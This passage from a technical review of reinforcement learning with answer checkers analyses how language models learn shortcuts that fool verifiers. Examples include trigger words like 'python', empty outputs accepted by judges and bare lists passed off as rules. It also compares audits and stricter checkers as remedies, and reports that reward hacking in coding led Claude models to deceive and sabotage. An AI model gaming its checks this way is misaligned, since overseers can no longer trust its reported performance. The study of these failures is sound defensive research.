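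This result doesn't contradict the noise formula, which covers only the average effect of the reward before clipping. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can favour what the model already tends to do. Suppose random rewards push a token up and down equally often over several steps on the same batch. A token that starts with a probability of 90% can never reach the usual upper clipping limit, but it stops contributing to downward updates once it falls below 72%, so likely tokens tend to gain probability. They argue that this strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

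*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) instead attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards could then raise scores by making memorised answers more likely. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

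*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. It reports gains from random rewards on some models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the cause of the gains remains unsettled. Contamination is the most direct explanation for the lack of gains on AIME 2025, but it doesn't easily explain gains on models that had not memorised the benchmark.

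The main problem for anyone comparing rewards is that a random reward, which carries no information about correctness, produced 74% of the gain from a correct one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested positive-only training, negative-only training and GRPO on the same Qwen model, and all three gains on MATH were smaller than the random-reward gain. However, their untrained model already solved nearly two thirds of the problems, which limited the room to improve. Without a random-reward run in the same set-up, it is hard to say how much of each gain depended on knowing which answers were right.

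Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer than interpreting either gain alone, because both runs start with the same prior knowledge. But memorised problems can still skew the comparison. A rule that concentrates probability on likely answers could gain extra pass@1 on those problems and so look better than a rule that keeps solutions varied. This makes differences of a point or two on MATH especially hard to interpret.

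Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use Qwen. The survey recommends adding a random-reward baseline, a second model family and benchmarks newer than the model. By that standard, the Llama comparisons by Xiong and colleagues and by Heckel and colleagues deserve more weight than their modest accuracy differences suggest.

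## Shortcuts that models learn to get past answer checkers

Random checker errors mostly slow training down, because nothing the model writes makes them more likely. But if a checker accepts every wrong answer that has a particular feature, the model can learn to produce that feature. Rollouts with the feature score +1, so training makes the feature more common, and the checker's false positive rate rises. Whether the shortcut takes over depends on how often the model uses it at the start and how much reward it earns compared with solving the problem.

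### When a shortcut takes over

GRPO rewards a shortcut most on problems the model can't yet solve. If seven of eight rollouts fail and the eighth gets a wrong answer past the checker, its advantage is +2.65. If the other seven are correct instead, all eight score +1 and every advantage is zero.

A small model shows how a shortcut spreads. Suppose a fraction f of rollouts use a shortcut that always gives a wrong answer, which the checker accepts with probability s. The rest are ordinary solutions, which are right with probability p. If one logit controls f, the average update changes it in proportion to

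$$f(1-f)(s-p)$$

The shortcut spreads while s is greater than p and declines once p is greater. Ordinary solutions also improve during training, which raises p, so the outcome depends on whether the shortcut spreads faster than they improve. The table gives the shortcut's share of rollouts when p has risen from 20% to 95%, assuming a second logit controls p and training follows the exact average update.

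| Shortcut's starting share | Checker always accepts it | Checker accepts it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 32% | 6% |
| 30% | 99% | 11% |

A shortcut that works half the time spreads until ordinary solutions succeed 50% of the time, then declines. A shortcut that always works never declines in this model, but if it starts out rare, the model being trained can master the task before the shortcut spreads. In the bottom-left case, fewer than 1% of the trained model's answers are right, even though it would solve 95% of problems if it attempted them without the shortcut.

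### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested exploitable checker errors under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker was exact except for one planted error. The table gives each model's true accuracy on 500 new problems.

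| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a common layout did little lasting harm because the models learned to use another. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every rollout scored +1 by about step 50. Most groups then had the same reward for every rollout, and learning stalled.

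With the keyword "Certainly", the models learned to start with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy levelled off. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like code, claim an output and give an arbitrary number instead of doing the calculation, so accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues then ran about 60 more experiments on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured its conditional advantage and how often the untrained model used it. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from an error-free checker, and it is negative if those outputs are wrong more often than the others.

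| Phrase | Starting share of outputs | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases differ mainly in how common they were, but the more common one ruined the model while the rarer one did no visible harm. The small model above also predicts a large difference. Starting from OLMo's 16% accuracy, a shortcut that always works and has an initial frequency of 5.9% would reach only 12% by the time ordinary solutions succeed 95% of the time, while one that starts at 12.8% would reach 78%. The actual difference was even larger, since OLMo solved problems without using the rarer phrase at all.

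Egashira and colleagues also tested rewarding the "python" error only some of the time. When it was rewarded 50% of the time, neither model exploited it and training was close to normal. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse, then started recovering after about step 100 but ended below its usual accuracy. Both results fit the comparison of s with p. Qwen's accuracy could rise well above 50%, but it reached only 85.6% with an error-free checker, slightly above 80%. Conditional advantage is calculated with an error-free checker and doesn't depend on how often the faulty one rewards the error, so a low value can't explain the 50% result, although *Checking the Checkers* gives that explanation.

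In these results, a checker's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, did more harm than accepting both, even though it let through fewer wrong answers. The damage also depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the checker error involving that word did not affect it, but accepting near misses made it collapse for most of the tolerances tested.

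### Exploits that nobody planted

Models have also exploited unintended weaknesses in language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes one run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs. The other five did not collapse under the same judge, so chance seems to affect whether a model finds an output that fools it.

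A bigger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. The survey reports that trivial outputs of this kind fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 15%. Judges that score individual steps have a similar weakness. When researchers rephrased the solutions of a model trained against one such judge, 43% of the model's gain in reward disappeared.

The type of judge may matter more. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on maths problems with a rule-based checker backed up by a judge. One judge, which its developers had fine-tuned for checking, was generative, meaning it writes out text before its verdict. After 450 steps, its reward kept diverging from GPT-4o's assessment, and the trained model's accuracy collapsed. With a discriminative judge, which only classifies the answer, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose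 to 21.7%. The judges also differed in size and training, so this comparison can't show that the output format caused the difference in results.

A program that checks answers by fixed rules can also accept answers that don't solve the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The checker tested whether the model's output sorted those same trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passed even though it contained no rule.

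To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and rechecked the same output. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Lists that passed, of 1,000 | On the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 |
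| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, longer RLVR | 13 | 7 |
| Eight models classed as not trained with RLVR | 0 | 0 |

The shortcuts were concentrated on hard puzzles, which fits the GRPO example, where a shortcut gains most when ordinary solutions fail. But GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and some models trained with RLVR produced none, so the finding that RLVR models consistently take shortcuts is too broad. The researchers also had to assume which training method OpenAI used for its models.

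Helff and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, one with each checker. With the original checker, the reward for passing it and the reward for finding a real rule diverged at around step 250, and the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each setting once and leave open whether the result carries over to maths.

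They also found that GPT-5 wrote lists in the form of a rule, and suggest that training may have encouraged it to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task asks for a rule, and a model that has failed to find one may still follow the requested format.

### Whether a −1 holds shortcuts back

A penalty for wrong answers applies only to answers that the checker rejects, so a shortcut that always passes is never penalised. The penalty may even make the model more likely to use the shortcut, because penalising failed ordinary solutions raises the probability of all other outputs.

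In the earlier example, 10% of rollouts use a shortcut that always passes, and ordinary solutions succeed 20% of the time. Under positive-only training, rewarding the shortcut raises its logit by an average of 0.09 per rollout, in units of the learning rate, and rewarding correct ordinary solutions lowers it by 0.018, for a net change of +0.072. Under negative-only training, 72% of rollouts are failed ordinary solutions, and penalising each one raises the shortcut's logit by 0.1. The net change is again +0.072, so on average the model learns the shortcut just as fast without ever being rewarded for it.

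The ±1 reward with no baseline combines the two and gives +0.144. A larger penalty strengthens the push without changing its direction, even if the shortcut passes only some of the time. Under GRPO, a reward of −1 for wrong answers has the same effect as a reward of 0.

The penalty can help when the same shortcut passes on some problems and fails on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker always accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. The table gives the approximate share after training.

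| Training method | Each problem accepts a different wrong answer | All problems accept the same one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average updates with Adam | 2.5% | 16% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 2.5% | 79% |
| Plain gradient descent | 5% | 100% |

If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems, it rejects that answer on the other 63. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, each rejection also makes the answer less likely on the problem where it is accepted. A wrong answer accepted on every problem gets no such rejections. When each problem had its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared an accepted wrong answer.

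Li and colleagues derive a condition much like the comparison of s with p. Under simplifying assumptions, a wrong answer shared across problems becomes more common if the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the network's overall pass rate. An error accepted on 30% of problems would spread while the network's pass rate is below 30% and decline once the rate rises above that. The condition is the same whether rejected answers score −1 or 0.

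In the Adam row, one bad run pulled the ten-run average up to 16%. The median run ended at 11%, slightly below the starting share. With larger steps, even a wrong answer that only one problem accepted could spread. The researchers planted the wrong answers during the network's initial training, so they don't know how a large model would find such errors by itself.

This may explain why Zhang found so little damage from weak tests in programming. Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks, with either the original tests or a much larger set. For the main model, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the false positives that Zhang audited were real bugs. Yet accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger set, and false positives didn't become more common over 400 steps. Different weak tests accepted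 different wrong programs, and the untrained models already produced the same errors. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, but nobody has measured how widely models reuse the errors in Zhang's data.

### What the checker's own scores cannot reveal

Reward can rise because a model is getting better at maths or because it is getting better at passing the checker. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record can't be used to tell which is happening, even if it includes every rollout, score and gradient. The checker gives an accepted answer the same score whether it is right or wrong, so training produces the same record either way. No method that uses only this record is guaranteed to detect accepted errors, identify them, or reduce them without also reducing right answers.

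The proof assumes that the correctness labels could be anything consistent with the checker. A mathematician who reads the solutions, or a second model that can do the sums, has outside knowledge that narrows the possibilities. More scores from the same checker can't replace that knowledge.

Moya and colleagues also work out when the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows. One part of their formula measures how learning to give right answers instead of rejected ones affects the shortcut, which it can help or hurt. The other part can only help the shortcut. For a given difference between the two kinds of answer, it increases with the shortcut's current share, so the shortcut's growth can lead to further growth. In simulations, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

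The researchers repeated this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. Right answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so copying probably became more common because it was easier to learn.

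### Comparing the remedies

Remedies either fix the flaw in the checker or add a second checker. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that had tested a defence against false positives that models can exploit during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter test (Helff and colleagues) | Renaming objects kept the gap near zero | Needs a suitable test for each kind of task |
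| Rules plus a discriminative judge (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | No sign of exploitation | Extra computing; a generative judge in the same role failed |
| Judge retrained on known exploits (*Checking the Checkers*) | Average false positives fell from 655 to 42 per run | Newly found exploits still worked 9–31% of the time |
| Trusted checker on some steps (Egashira and colleagues) | Every tenth step largely prevented plateaus; collapse required every second step | Needs a trusted checker; the shortcut usually remained |
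| Audits of accepted answers (Moya and colleagues) | 95.2% right when auditing a quarter of them | One planted shortcut in a small model |
| Audit before training (Zhang) | Predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs | Tested on code; better tests hardly improved accuracy |
| Excluding easily guessed questions | None in the survey | Fewer problems, or work to rewrite them |

Combining checkers helps only if the combination rejects more wrong answers. Using a judge to recheck answers that the first checker rejected can let more wrong answers through, because any shortcut that fools the judge then earns a reward. Requiring both the checker and the judge to accept an answer would block shortcuts that fool only one of them, but would also reject more right answers. This may still be worthwhile where models are likely to exploit a checker, since Egashira and colleagues' models recovered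 much better from systematic rejections of right answers than from exploitable acceptances of wrong ones.

A trusted checker can help even if the model keeps the shortcut. In most of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the model learned to include the trigger and also answer correctly. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the steps that used the trusted one.

Audits during training have to catch more shortcuts if they only change the score of each wrong answer they find from +1 to −1. Training then stops favouring shortcuts only if they are rewarded less often than ordinary solutions, so the audit must catch a share greater than 1 − p, where p is the success rate of ordinary solutions. When p is 20%, the audit has to catch more than 80% of shortcuts. A heavier penalty for caught shortcuts alone would lower this threshold. If they scored −10 and other wrong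 answers stayed at −1, catching 15% would be enough. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would weaken that effect by limiting how strongly one rollout can count.

Moya and colleagues' method does better than rescoring, at least on their task. It computes the update that would make the audited wrong answers less likely, then removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. To a first approximation, the probability taken from wrong answers then goes to right ones. This guarantee assumes that audits cover every shortcut the model uses, but the method worked in the experiment when audits covered a quarter of them.

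The main drawback of auditing is the number of judgements it requires. If the checker had accepted half of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million rollouts, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would have taken about 670,000 judgements. Any practical auditor at that scale would probably be another model, which might have exploitable errors of its own.

Testing the checker before training takes fewer resources. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These failures predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Checking the Checkers* reports that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. For maths, Xin's method of rewriting reference answers can also find false positives. The tester changes an answer in a way that must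 change its meaning, so any checker that still accepts it is definitely wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes finding such faults before a model does by fuzzing, a software testing technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs.

A tester who finds several errors in an answer checker should first fix those shared by many problems. Li and colleagues built two kinds of error into their checker, which accepted one wrong answer on every problem and another that differed between problems. Removing either kind eliminated the same number of errors, but removing the shared one left accuracy higher than removing the other, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 points at a larger one. The checker's own scores stayed above 97% in every case.

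Excluding easily guessed questions addresses a slightly different problem. A lucky guess is a correct answer, but guessing is still a shortcut. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so it earns more reward on average than reasoning does when the model's solve rate is below 25%. This supports ByteDance's choice to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, although the survey lists no experiment that isolates the benefit.

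### Wider misbehaviour

The best-known evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour comes from coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught Claude models about ways to pass tests without solving the task, then trained them on programming tasks where those methods worked. The models learned to cheat and became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings.

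The experiments with faulty maths checkers measured whether answers were right but didn't test for deception in other settings, so they provide no evidence that these checkers cause wider misbehaviour. Zhang points out that ordinary false positives lack the element of cheating that seems to matter in MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. For example, a model that gets +1 despite a rounding error hasn't done anything like tampering with a test. It is less clear whether giving an empty answer that a judge wrongly accepts counts as cheating. Testing models trained with such judges for deception would show whether the distinction holds.
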